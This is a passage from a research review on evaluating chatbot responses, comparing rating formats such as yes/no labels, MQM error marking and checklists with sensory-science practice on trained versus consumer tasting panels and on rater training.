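| Subject | Yes/no labels | Rating of each message | Rating of the conversation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | False facts 6, correct facts 5 | Informativeness 4 | 2 | 1 |
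| Emotion | Lack of empathy 5, empathy 3 | Emotional understanding 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Consistency | Self-contradiction 5, repetition 3, contradicting the user 1 | Consistency 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | Irrelevant 2, ignoring the user 2 | Relevance 3 | 2 | 0 |

The labels did well on facts and emotion but no better than ratings on relevance. Some of their advantage may come from having more data. All four formats used 32 conversations or pairs, but those conversations contain nearly 500 chatbot messages, each with its own label, while a comparison yields only a winner for each pair. The measures in the same row also don't cover exactly the same attribute, since a chatbot that never mentions a fact makes no factual errors but isn't informative.

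ABC-Eval's yes-or-no labels provided more distinct information than ratings of whole conversations, which may reflect a smaller halo effect. Ratings of individual messages also provided more distinct information, even though they used the same five-point scale as the whole-conversation ratings. Annotators rated individual messages on one attribute per task, but rated whole conversations on all eight attributes together. Separating the tasks, or judging one message at a time, may therefore have mattered more than replacing the scale with yes or no.

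The chatbots date from 2021 or earlier, and about 15% to 20% of their messages contradicted common sense. Current chatbots make such mistakes less often, so the labels would be rarer and agreement on them harder to estimate.

### Marking errors in translations

If experts are more reliable than crowd raters but used a different rating format, either their expertise or the format could explain the difference. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, mostly avoided this problem by testing professional translators with both formats. They used ten translations of each of two sets of news articles, one from English to German and one from Chinese to English. Two or three of each ten were by people. Crowd raters scored every segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6. Six professionals used the same scale, and six others marked errors under a scheme called Multidimensional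 Quality Metrics (MQM).

The MQM raters highlighted up to five errors in a segment, gave each a category such as mistranslation or awkward style, and rated it major, minor or neutral. A major error added 5 penalty points, most minor errors added 1, and a minor punctuation error added 0.1. A segment too garbled to mark received 25 penalty points. The table shows where the human translations ranked among the ten.

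| Translations by people | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (three) | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
| Chinese to English (two) | 2nd, 7th | 1st, 2nd | 1st, 2nd |

Most of the change came from replacing the crowd with professionals, since changing the professionals' format hardly affected the rankings. The crowd's average scores for the best and worst English-to-German translations differed by only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for professionals on the same scale. The human translation that the crowd ranked fifth was a deliberately free paraphrase, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd raters prefer literal translations because literal ones are easier to check.

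Format mattered more for scoring individual segments than for comparing whole systems. The professionals' segment scores in the two formats had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, partly because different people did the scoring. A company choosing between two translation systems could use either format, but one looking for bad sentences would get noticeably different lists from the two formats.

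Pairs of professionals agreed more when they marked errors than when they rated on a scale. For English to German, average agreement was 0.58 with error marking and 0.30 with the scale. For Chinese to English, it was 0.41 and 0.17. To compare the formats, the researchers sorted the error scores into seven bands. A single minor error and a single major error fell in the same band, so many disagreements about seriousness didn't count. The professionals who marked errors were also trained in the scheme. Error marking probably improved agreement, but these figures may overstate by how much.

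Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking also separates close systems better than the scale does, but their results for two Chinese-to-English systems show little improvement. The systems differed by 0.04 points on the scale and, in error marking, by 0.19 penalty points according to the paper's text or 0.29 according to its table of scores. Because a penalty point isn't worth the same as a point on the scale, we can compare the gaps by dividing each by the difference between the best and worst machine translations in that format. This gives about 29% for the scale and 35% for error marking.

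Raters who mark errors still differ in leniency. The strictest English-to-German rater gave 45% more penalty points on average than the most lenient, and for Chinese to English the difference was 79%, though the raters had partly different documents. Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Under this scheme, the false sentence about gallstones would add 5 penalty points to an answer, the same as five clumsy phrases. Medical researchers would presumably penalise the false sentence more heavily.

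### Simpler ways to mark errors

In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), raters mark errors and their severity but don't sort them into categories. The study found that the method was about as good as MQM or better, took less time, and didn't require highly trained annotators. This suggests that raters of chatbot responses could highlight a false sentence without deciding whether it is an error of fact, an omission or bad advice.

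The number of errors marked depends far more on the raters than on the method. Raters in the study marked 0.45 errors per segment with the simpler method and 0.53 with MQM. Earlier MQM raters had marked seven times as many as these MQM raters, and *Error Span Annotation* mainly attributes that difference to the raters themselves. A chatbot with two marked errors per answer in one project therefore isn't necessarily worse than one with half an error per answer in another.

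*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tests another change, having raters revise error marks made earlier by themselves, another rater or a program. It reports better ratings, even with expert raters. When a program had made the marks, revising them took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese to English translations, but only 2% less for English to German. For factual accuracy, a second rater could catch an error that the first missed, but might also trust the existing marks and stop looking.

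### Checklists and itemised rubrics

Raters using an itemised rubric answer yes or no to criteria written in advance. HealthBench's physicians worked this way and still disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so splitting a judgement into items doesn't guarantee agreement. The items also have to be clear. A criterion such as "gives appropriate advice" leaves nearly as much to the rater's judgement as a five-point scale does.

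*RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, reports a large benefit from yes-or-no items. Its automated scorer, which uses a tree of these items, agreed with six experts more closely than a baseline that gave holistic scores (ICC of 0.876 against 0.291). Kappa rose from 0.431 to 0.787. But both scorers were automated and may also have used different criteria, so the result doesn't show that two people using the items would agree with each other more often than two people using a scale.

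Splitting an attribute that combines several questions into separate items would probably help. In *MATRI* (2026), three medical professionals judged 59 answers from a maternal health assistant, though some answers went to only one or two of them. Weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness but 0.14 for communication quality, which covered tone, clarity and alarmism. *MATRI* attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of these qualities. The raters may also have weighed them differently, since an answer can be clear but needlessly frightening. Asking about each quality separately would show whether the professionals disagreed about how clear the answers were or about how much clarity should count.

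A checklist can also pass knowledge from experts to crowd raters. Suppose a gastroenterologist writes the item "Says that a gallstone larger than 3 cm raises the risk of cancer". Any careful crowd rater can then see that the gallstone answer fails it, without knowing about gallstones. But the expert has to anticipate the error, which is practical for a fixed set of test questions and much less so for whatever users ask.

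### Presence first, then severity

Researchers can also combine a yes-or-no question with a scale. For example, Chi and colleagues' raters first said whether a behaviour was present and, if they said it was, rated its strength from 1 to 4.

This format suits rare behaviours because an average score hides how common they are. If 10% of a chatbot's replies strongly take the user's side (scoring 4) and the rest don't at all (scoring 0), its average is 0.4. A second chatbot that slightly takes the user's side (scoring 1) in 40% of replies has the same average. A developer might urgently want to fix the first chatbot and leave the second alone. In the main dataset, the language-model judges found each endorsing behaviour in 19% to 40% of replies, so the yes-or-no answers provided most of the information. They found each soothing behaviour in 80% to 93% of replies, so the strength ratings were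 more useful for those behaviours.

Asking separately whether a behaviour is present also distinguishes raters who missed it from raters who misjudged its strength. An ordinary scale from 0 to 4 treats scores of 0 and 2, where one rater saw nothing, as being as far apart as scores of 1 and 3, where both saw the behaviour but disagreed about its strength. With the separate question, Chi and colleagues found that lay raters often didn't notice endorsing at all, which the raters' low ICC alone wouldn't have shown.

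Researchers lose this advantage if they turn the answers back into a single score from 0 to 4 and report only that. They can keep it by reporting how often raters agree that a behaviour is present, then comparing strength ratings only where both raters saw it. Those will tend to be the clearest cases, so raters may agree less about strength in subtle ones.

Chi and colleagues also say that asking first whether a behaviour is present avoids the instability of weighted kappa when the behaviour is rare. That is only partly true, because ordinary kappa for the yes-or-no answers is also unstable when few of them are "yes". Reporting the share of confirmed cases that raters found is safer.

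Raters may also learn that answering "no" is quicker, because it skips the question about strength. With nine behaviours to check per reply, raters paid by the task have an incentive to report fewer of them. Researchers could reduce this incentive by asking another short question after a "no".

### What finer questions cost

Detailed questions take much longer to answer. The table shows the median times in Finch and colleagues' study and the estimated cost of having one annotator judge all 400 conversations at $20 an hour.

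| Format | Median minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the whole conversation | 2.8 | $374 |
| Comparisons | 4.4 per pair | $290 |
| Ratings of each message | 19.9 | $2,658 |
| All 16 yes/no labels for each message | 25.6 | $3,414 |
| Labels kept in the final version | 15.2 | $2,023 |

The cost comes mainly from judging every message, since the final version's yes-or-no labels took less time than ratings of each message. For the price of those labels, a developer could have five people rate each whole conversation. If one person's rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of five would have a reliability of about 0.77. A fair comparison would therefore give each format the same budget rather than the same number of raters.

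Checking facts was especially slow. Annotators received $1.96 per conversation for the two labels about facts and $0.44 for the one about insulting or hateful messages. At the target rate of $20 an hour, that paid for about six minutes on the two factual labels and just over one minute on the other.

Long lists of labels are also tiring to use. In the first ABC-Eval pilot, annotators had to track four to nine labels at a time, which they told the researchers was too much, and alpha was only 0.18. In the second pilot, each task had one to four labels, and alpha was 0.49. Much of that rise came from using more graduate annotators, but among graduates alone alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The pilots used only a few conversations, and different ones each time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

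Researchers can save money by using the expensive format only for their most important results. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), a later translation study, used professional error marking for its main results and a simple scale, also with professionals, for side experiments. Freitag and colleagues found that spreading 900 error-marked segments across many documents, with three consecutive sentences from each, gave more accurate system rankings than taking longer stretches from fewer documents.

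A detailed checklist can also omit what matters most. Pan and colleagues give an example in which two answers explain how to reach a campus, but none of the four checklist items covers whether the directions are correct. The first answer passes two items by naming two travel options and mentioning cost. The second passes the other two by recommending one option and using no more than 12 words. The winner therefore depends on the weights. If the first two items are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights reverses the result.

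People who write checklists may prefer items like these because raters can check them quickly and will agree on them. A checklist for the gallstone case might cover whether the answer acknowledges the woman's worry, uses plain language, names warning signs, says when to see a doctor and invites further questions. The answer would pass all five, and raters would probably agree almost perfectly. Adding "Highlight anything else that is wrong" at the end would at least let a rater who knows about large gallstones record the error.

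## What does sensory science show about trained and untrained panels?

Food companies have long faced a problem much like rating chatbots' responses. They need to know how creamy a dessert is and whether people will like it, and must decide whether to ask a few trained tasters or many ordinary customers. Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive products through taste, smell, sight and touch, have compared the two kinds of panel since at least the 1970s.

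### Describing and liking

Sensory scientists have traditionally had about ten trained assessors describe a product by rating attributes such as bitterness or thickness, and a much larger group of consumers say how much they like it. *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* (Ares and Varela, 2017) explains the reasons for this division, then argues against reserving the descriptive task for trained assessors.

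Trained assessors don't rate how much they like a product, because their training teaches them to ignore their own preferences and a panel of ten can't represent a market. Consumers traditionally don't describe products, because they take in a product as a whole, may not know what a word like "astringent" means, and may let their liking affect their ratings. In the terms used for AI responses, trained panels give attribute ratings and consumers give overall preferences.

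Differences in liking between consumers are real, not errors, so researchers need enough people to detect them. In *Exploring The Sensory and Aroma Characteristics of Rakı Through Check-All-That-Apply*, Darıcı (2026) had 100 consumers rate nine samples of rakı, a Turkish aniseed spirit, on a nine-point scale of liking. Darıcı used these scores to divide them into a group of 55, whose average scores for the samples ranged from 6.3 to 7.0, and a group of 45, whose averages ranged from 4.7 to 6.1. The groups also differed in age and drinking habits, which the method didn't guarantee. The first consisted mainly of people aged 30 to 45 who drank rakı several times a month, and the second was younger and drank it less often. Eight tasters would have been too few to give a useful estimate of each group's size.

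### Preparing a descriptive panel

Trained panels usually use descriptive analysis, in which panellists agree on a product's attributes and then rate the product on each one. In *Classical Descriptive Analysis*, Heymann, King and Hopfer recommend 8 to 12 panellists, each of whom tastes every sample three times.

Many panel leaders start by testing volunteers' senses. Ares and Varela cite an estimate that 30% of volunteers aren't sensitive or reliable enough to qualify. Heymann and colleagues do little screening beyond what the task requires, such as a test for colour blindness if colour matters. In over 30 years they have found that almost anyone who is motivated and follows instructions can learn the work. They also cite a study in which screening seemed to make a panel perform worse, perhaps because the long selection process made people lose interest.

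Wine judges and professional coffee tasters are reportedly harder to train than people who are new to the product. This reflects the distinction between domain expertise and training in the rating task. According to Ares and Varela, professional tasters usually work alone or in small groups and have never calibrated their judgements with a panel. In one wine study they cite, members of a trained panel agreed with each other more closely than experts did, but the experts distinguished better between attributes.

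The panel then develops a vocabulary. In the first session, panellists taste two or three very different samples and silently write down words for the differences. The leader lists the words on a board, and over the next sessions the panel tastes the remaining samples, merges synonyms and settles on a list. Each word has to name something the leader could prepare a sample of, such as "green vegetable". This rules out "yummy", because it expresses liking, and "complexity", because the leader couldn't prepare a sample of it. Darıcı's trained panel did rate complexity, and it was one of 28 attributes, out of 37, on which the panel found no significant difference between the rakı samples.

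Tasters who notice a difference that the score sheet doesn't cover tend to record it under another attribute, which sensory scientists call dumping. Heymann and colleagues recommend adding a line labelled "Other" to reduce it. Dumping could also occur when people rate AI responses. Someone who thought the gallstone answer unsafe, but could score only tone and clarity, might lower one of those scores.

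Physical reference samples show whether panellists mean the same thing by a word. In one of Heymann and colleagues' panels, several people agreed that a sample smelled woody. When the leader passed round wine with oak chips in it, they disagreed intensely, because for some of them "woody" meant the smell of debris on a forest floor. The panel replaced the word with "oak" and "mushroom". In another panel, one man insisted that a red wine smelled of violets, while most of the others said blackberry jam. After smelling a sample of each, he realised he had been using "violets" for the smell of blackberry jam. Counting how often people chose the same word would have overstated agreement in the first panel and understated it in the second.

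Finding a good reference for a term takes work. When a Chardonnay panel wanted to use the word "apple", its leader prepared nine candidate references from fresh apples, canned apples, juice and baby food. Panellists scored each from 1 (exactly what they meant) to 9 (nothing like it). Chopped Granny Smith in wine had the best median score, 1.5, while the others ranged from 2.5 to 6.5.

Panellists then practise until they can match every reference sample to its word when the samples are labelled only with code numbers. Heymann and colleagues repeat this test before every tasting session, so the panel leader can spot a problem if someone's accuracy suddenly drops. Companies that follow the international standard may train people in stages. DLG's *Practice guide for sensory panel training Part 2* (2018), from a German agricultural and food organisation, describes basic training, advanced training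 and an introduction to the product being tested.

### Three checks on each panellist

Before collecting real data, the panel leader checks discrimination, repeatability and agreement. Discrimination means that a panellist's scores differ more between products than between tastings of the same product. Repeatability means that the panellist gives the same product a similar score each time. Agreement means that panellists see the same differences between products. Someone who gives every sample a 5 is perfectly repeatable but doesn't discriminate. Someone who uses the scale backwards can be discriminating and repeatable but still disagree with everyone else.

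Westling, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory variation of landrace peas (Pisum sativum L.)*, trained 12 students for 20 hours over ten sessions, with feedback and discussion. The panel then rated three pea varieties in each of two evaluations, using 20 attributes of smell and taste. It distinguished the varieties on every attribute except spicy taste in the second evaluation. Repeatability was poor for nutty taste in the first evaluation and for fermented smell in the second.

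Westling and colleagues also excluded one panellist whose repeated scores for the same peas varied too much. HelpSteer2, by contrast, kept the ratings that were closest to other people's. If only one panellist detects a musty smell but does so every time, their scores are repeatable, but selecting for agreement might discard them.

### Moskowitz's challenge

In 1996, the sensory scientist Howard Moskowitz argued that consumers could rate the intensity of attributes accurately, with results similar to those of trained panels. Others, including Dugle in 1997 and Hough in 1998, strongly criticised him, and the argument continued for two decades. Ares and Varela review the three main reasons for preferring trained panels: sensitivity, reliability and cost.

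The evidence on whether training makes people more sensitive is mixed. Ares and Varela cite eight studies in which training made people better at telling samples apart (including Labbe, Rytz and Hugi, 2004) and three in which it had no effect. They cite two others in which trained and untrained people could detect equally faint smells. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, but training evidently helps in many cases. Ares and Varela think much of the advantage comes from familiarity with the procedure and skill in putting perceptions into words, rather than from sharper senses.

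Ares and Varela argue that the usual comparison of reliability is unfair because trained assessors get definitions, reference samples and practice, while consumers often get a scale and hardly any instructions. The same objection applies to Kumar and colleagues' comparison of crowd raters with Gemini. Ares and Varela cite several studies in which a short introduction to the task improved consumers' performance. In descriptive analysis, too, the first few training sessions bring the largest gains.

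A factory that tests products every day or every month saves money by keeping a trained panel, but a company that develops a product only a few times a year usually spends less by recruiting consumers for each test.

A trained panel's careful procedure can also remove something that matters to consumers. Ares and Varela give a hypothetical example of two espressos made from the same coffee in different machines. The foam on top affects how bitter the coffee tastes. To give everyone an identical sample, the panel leader might pour many cups into a flask, destroying the foam. The panel would then find the two coffees equally bitter, while consumers might reject one as too bitter. Both groups would be right about what they drank, because only the consumers' coffee still had its foam.

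Ares and Varela conclude that the debate is over and that consumers can replace trained assessors in most situations. That is a strong conclusion for an opinion paper, especially one that relies on several of their own studies. But they say trained panels are better at detecting subtle differences and at comparing products tasted months apart, and are probably irreplaceable in quality control.

Consumers may fail to notice a defect, or may like it. In an olive oil study that Ares and Varela cite, most consumers liked an oil more when it had fusty, musty or rancid flavours. The false sentence in the gallstone answer could be a defect that raters like, since it makes the answer more reassuring.

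### Scattered scores and similar averages

Consumers can disagree widely with each other while their average scores closely resemble a trained panel's. Ares and two colleagues found this in 2011 with vanilla milk desserts. Most of the consumers couldn't use an unmarked line scale to show how the desserts' textures differed, and their scores varied most for complex attributes such as creaminess. But their averages led to the same conclusions as the trained panel's about which desserts differed, even though the two groups used different ranges of the scale.

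Ares and Varela list other studies with similar results, including Worch, Lê and Punter (2010). Husson, Le Dien and Pagès (2001), in *Which value can be granted to sensory profiles given by consumers?*, found both consensus and reproducibility in one set of consumer data. They conclude only that researchers can't rule out consumer profiles in advance, and one dataset can't support much more than that.

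An invented example shows how both things can be true. Six consumers rate the creaminess of three desserts from 0 to 10.

| Taster | Dessert A | Dessert B | Dessert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Consumer 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Consumer 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Consumer 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Consumer 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Consumer 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Consumers' average | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Trained panel's average | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

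The trained panel ranks A creamiest, then B, then C. None of the six consumers ranks the desserts in exactly that order, but their average scores follow it because their errors partly cancel out. A single consumer's score has a reliability, measured by ICC(2,1), of only 0.23. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average score of 100 such consumers would have a reliability of 0.97.

To see how many consumers it takes to match a trained panel, suppose that people on average score one dessert a point creamier than another. The gap varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 3 points among consumers and 1 point among trained assessors. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 63% of consumers and 84% of assessors will score the creamier dessert higher. Because the standard deviation is three times as large among consumers, it takes nine times as many of them to estimate the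 average gap with the same precision, so 90 consumers would match 10 assessors.

Averaging ratings works only if most people mean roughly the same thing by the word. Suppose half the consumers think "creamy" means thick and the other half think it means smooth. The first half score a thick, lumpy dessert 8 and a thin, smooth one 2, and the second half do the reverse. Both desserts average 5 even though everyone noticed a large difference, and recruiting more consumers wouldn't help. Heymann's panel had the same problem with "woody" and solved it by smelling oak chips.

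### Training on familiar beers

Abdi, Valentin and Chollet (2005), in *Do trained assessors generalize their knowledge to new stimuli?*, tested whether training with some beers helps people judge others. They trained a group for two years to describe beer flavours, then compared it with novices on beers from the training and on new ones. The trained group was better than the novices at telling the familiar beers apart, but not the new ones. It was better at matching both familiar and new beers to descriptions. Abdi and colleagues infer that what people learn about perceiving flavours is harder to generalise than what they learn about describing them.

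Van Doorn, Watson and colleagues reviewed this study and 11 others in *The influence of training and expertise on the multisensory perception of beer*. They report that the study had 19 trained people, who practised for an hour a week, and 20 novices. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the training may have helped a little with new beers without the study detecting it.

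An earlier experiment by Chollet and Valentin, also described by Van Doorn and colleagues, suggests that training taught people to recognise the specific flavours they had practised. Twenty-two people practised detecting 15 added flavours for an hour a week over 11 weeks, and 18 others had no training. Both groups then tasted six commercial beers and six versions of a commercial beer, each with an added flavour. The untrained group sorted the beers in much the same way as the trained group, and matched the commercial ones to written descriptions just as well. The trained group did better only at matching the beers with added flavours. It recognised lilac and metallic notes as faults, while the untrained group missed them and called those beers "light" and "insipid". All six added flavours had been in the training, so the experiment didn't test whether the trained group would notice other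 faults.

*Becoming a beer expert* (2015) found the same limit with a simpler kind of training. Beer drinkers tasted beers, guessed whether each was top-fermented or bottom-fermented, and received feedback. They learned the correct category for each of those beers but couldn't apply what they learned to other beers.

Van Doorn and colleagues warn against generalising from one product to another. They find that training helps more consistently with wine than with beer. They also cite a study in which wine experts described wine more consistently than novices did, but coffee experts were no more consistent than novices in describing coffee. They point out that a "novice" in these studies may have drunk beer daily for decades, which would hide some of the benefit of experience.

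Chatbot responses vary much more than beers do, so a rater who has practised spotting false statements about gallstones may never use that knowledge again. Learning what counts as a serious error should be useful more widely, just as skill in matching descriptions carried over to new beers.

### Ticking, sorting and ranking

Consumers struggle with rating scales because each person uses the numbers differently and nobody has given them reference samples. Ares and Varela therefore recommend either correcting for those differences statistically or using tasks that don't need a scale. In sorting, people group similar products. In projective mapping, also called Napping, they arrange products on a sheet so that similar ones are close together. In flash profile, they choose their own words for the differences and rank the products on each one.

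In check-all-that-apply, an even simpler method, people taste a product and tick every listed word that describes it. For Darıcı's study, the trained panel turned its technical vocabulary into 41 terms that ordinary drinkers would understand. The researchers explained the form and gave consumers a list of references for the terms. Each of the 100 consumers then ticked terms for all nine samples over two sessions, and Darıcı compared how many people had ticked each term for each sample. To choose terms for a map of the products, she used a lenient cut-off that about one in five terms would have passed even if none had really distinguished the samples.

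The number of ticks measures how many people noticed an attribute, which isn't the same as its strength. If 70 of 100 people tick "creamy" for one dessert and 40 do for another, the first is probably creamier. But two desserts that are both obviously creamy might get 95 ticks each even if one is much creamier. *Comparison of three sensory profiling methods based on consumer perception* (Reinbach, Giacalone and colleagues, 2014) included a version of the method in which people also rated the intensity of each attribute they had ticked. Chi and colleagues' two-step questions worked in much the same way.

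An unchecked box is also ambiguous, because the taster may have rejected the word or not read it. ABC-Eval avoids this by requiring a yes or no for every label.

Ares and Varela report that these methods usually give results comparable to descriptive analysis, and that consumer panels repeat their results well as a group. They acknowledge that researchers still need better tools to show that a particular consumer panel is reliable. For AI responses, raters could describe tone quickly by ticking words such as "warm", "blunt" or "patronising", because 100 people could do this without agreeing on whether the gallstone answer's warmth deserves a 4 or a 5.

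### Does asking about attributes change liking?

Companies often want consumers to describe a product and say how much they like it in the same session. This saves money, but the first task may affect the second. Someone who spends two minutes checking a product for 41 attributes may notice a bitterness they would otherwise have ignored. Ares and Varela point out that people put little thought into food in everyday life, whereas some descriptive tests make them analyse it closely.

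Darıcı's consumers all ticked the terms before rating their liking, so the study can't show whether ticking the terms changed the ratings. A clear test would randomly assign half the consumers to rate only their liking, then compare the two groups' average scores and product rankings. The averages could stay the same while the ranking changed if ticking the terms drew attention to a fault in just one product.

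Such questions do seem to affect ratings of AI responses, since overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' study tracked errors more closely when raters had completed a checklist first. This helps developers who want considered judgements, but it makes the scores a worse guide to what users will like, because users don't go through a checklist before judging an answer.

### Strict tasters and erratic ones

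A statistical model can deal with some of the differences in how people use a scale. Ariakpomu (2025), in *Application of Rasch Analysis in Sensory Difference Testing*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds, uses a Rasch model for this. The model estimates how likely a taster is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = product + attribute + taster's leniency − threshold for score k

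The product term is higher for products that taste stronger overall, and the attribute term is higher for attributes that are strong across all the products. If a taster is one unit more lenient, their odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 2.7 times as high. Because the model estimates leniency separately, it can compare products fairly even if some tasters are much stricter than others. The thesis also includes a term for repeated sessions.

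A fit value then measures how far each person's scores are from the model's predictions. A value of 1 means the scores have as much random variation as the model predicts, and 2 means twice as much. In one study, 67 untrained people rated five flavours in three kinds of Jaffa cake, a small sponge cake with orange jam and chocolate. They tasted each kind three times. When Ariakpomu analysed all three rounds together, 82% of the tasters had fit values in the acceptable range of 0.5 to 1.5, and 5% were above 2. When she analysed each round separately, only 61% to 69% were in the acceptable range.

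The tasters were least consistent about saltiness, although one product's label listed at least seven times as much salt as the other two labels. Ariakpomu suggests that the salt was too faint in all three for people to be sure they were tasting it. But some ratings of orange flavour and sweetness also seemed erratic, even though both were easy to perceive, so she thinks untrained people need help with definitions as well as faint tastes.

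Another study in the thesis applies the model to a trained and an untrained panel that rated chocolate-orange spreads. When an untrained panel agrees poorly, this kind of analysis can show whether its members are each consistent but differ in strictness, which the model can correct, or whether their scores follow no clear pattern, which it can't.

The same approach could work for AI responses, with responses in place of products, as long as raters' work overlaps enough to compare them. It assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about everything. The rater in Hakimi and colleagues' study who was harsh only on comments about welfare and economic competition would break that assumption and should show up as a poor fit. A gastroenterologist among crowd raters might also fit poorly, after giving low accuracy scores to gallstone answers that everyone else rates highly. Researchers should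 therefore check a poorly fitting rater's ratings before removing that rater.

### Limits of the comparison with AI responses

The comparison with tasting panels works best for tone. People perceive warmth, as they do creaminess, and may use the same word for different things. Researchers can ask raters what they mean, agree on a vocabulary with them and check how consistently each person rates the same reply. The traditional division of labour between trained and untrained panels also fits Kumar and colleagues' results on empathy, in which experts agreed more about what a reply did, while the crowd's judgments came closer to how it made the recipient feel.

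Reference samples are harder to make for text. A rubric can include scored example responses, as HelpSteer's guidelines did, and a researcher could write the opening of the gallstone answer at three levels of warmth. But wine with oak chips contains oak regardless of what the panel thinks, whereas an example response scores 4 for warmth only because the rubric's writers gave it that score. Warmth also depends on context. "That must have been unsettling to hear" suits a woman worried about a scan but would be odd in reply to a question about train times.

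Sensory studies also collect far more ratings for each item. Darıcı had 100 people rate how much they liked each of nine samples of rakı, which produced 900 scores. Having 100 people rate each of HelpSteer's roughly 37,000 responses would produce 3.7 million scores per attribute.

The comparison doesn't hold for accuracy. A dessert that nearly all consumers find creamy is creamy in the sense that matters to the company selling it, but the gallstone answer is wrong about the size of the stone even if nearly all raters find it accurate. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share, and adding raters can make the wrong verdict more likely. If each rater has a 30% chance of noticing the false sentence, a majority of three raters will notice it 22% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 8% of the time.

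Beer researchers added a lilac note to the beer, so they knew that their untrained tasters had missed it. Researchers who study AI responses can similarly add a false sentence to an accurate answer and count how many raters find it.

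## Do training, selection or more raters close the gap with experts?

Crowd raters may pass the gallstone answer because they score its false sentence leniently, read carelessly or don't know that large stones are riskier. Training can give raters a common standard, selection can remove the careless ones, and adding raters evens out errors that differ from person to person. None of this gives raters medical knowledge, unless the training covers gallstones.

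### Frame-of-reference training

Personnel psychologists have studied rater training for decades, because managers' scores for their employees can affect pay and promotion. The method they now favour is frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981. It teaches raters a shared idea of what each score means. Applied to the accuracy of AI responses, a session might go like this:

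1. The trainer defines accuracy and reads out the description of each point on the scale.
2. The trainer shows answers that clearly deserve a 1, a 3 and a 5, and explains why.
3. Everyone rates the gallstone answer alone, then the group compares scores.
4. The trainer reveals the score an expert panel agreed on, say 2, and explains that the false sentence could lead the woman to skip an appointment. A rater who gave a 4 because everything else was correct learns that the scale puts more weight on consequences.

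The group then repeats the last two steps with other answers. Tasting panels learn from reference samples in much the same way.

*Teaching raters to see*, a paper on assessing students in the health professions, divides rating into recognising what matters, interpreting it against the rubric and turning the interpretation into a score. According to the paper, frame-of-reference training addresses the last two steps. This limits its use for accuracy ratings, because crowd raters mostly fail at the first step, recognising the error.

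Two meta-analyses have estimated how much the training helps. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) with more than four times as many studies. Rating accuracy improved by 0.83 standard deviations in the earlier analysis and 0.50 in the later one, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the earlier estimate and 69% by the later one. The drop may come from the larger set of studies or from differences in how they measured accuracy.

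Roch and colleagues found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others, so the choice of measure matters. Training seems to help most with Borman's differential accuracy, which is roughly how well a rater's scores follow the experts' scores from one employee to the next. That is encouraging if the goal is for raters to tell good responses from bad ones.

In these studies, a rater usually counts as accurate if their scores are close to an expert panel's. Tone ratings depend on a convention, so to rate tone accurately, a rater mostly needs to learn the experts' standard. Learning the standard is only a small part of rating factual accuracy, because the rater still has to spot the error.

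An earlier method, rater error training, warns raters about habits such as leniency and the halo effect. It can reduce those habits, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that it sometimes makes ratings less accurate. Perhaps raters start to avoid high or similar scores even when a response deserves them. The gallstone answer, for example, is both kind and clear, so a rater who lowered its kindness or clarity score to avoid a halo effect would make the rating less accurate.

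Rosales Sánchez and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which people watched a video of an office worker and rated the worker's performance. Among 85 students, those who took a course combining four kinds of training came closest to the experts' ratings of how well the worker did the job. No course changed the students' ratings of how much the worker helped the organisation beyond the job, although the combined course improved those ratings among 42 employees. These results are tentative because each group of students had only 15 to 19 people.

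### Practice, feedback and explanation

The parts of frame-of-reference training have different effects. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested them separately and found that repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, particularly when they received feedback. Teaching the content of the standard made raters agree more with each other but didn't make them more accurate. A project that judged its training only by Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, would therefore have concluded that teaching the standard worked.

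Training doesn't always help, even when it follows the recommended method. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees who were suturing and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. With about 24 surgeons in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

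*Workplace-based assessment*, another medical study, suggests that rater training often helps less than expected because it teaches people to use a form without addressing the standards they already have. The psychiatrists who still disagreed about AI disclaimers after their calibration session may be an example. A trainer would have needed to make that difference explicit and settle what the rubric required.

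### Short training with machine-written text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a language model had written each of several short stories, news articles and recipes. Without training, workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

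Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new people one of three kinds of training before the GPT-3 task. Some read instructions about which features to look for. Others practised on three single texts and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each. The rest practised by comparing three pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by the model. Accuracy rose to 55% at most, and only the practice with single texts produced a statistically significant improvement. With that training, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none of these three gains was significant on its own.

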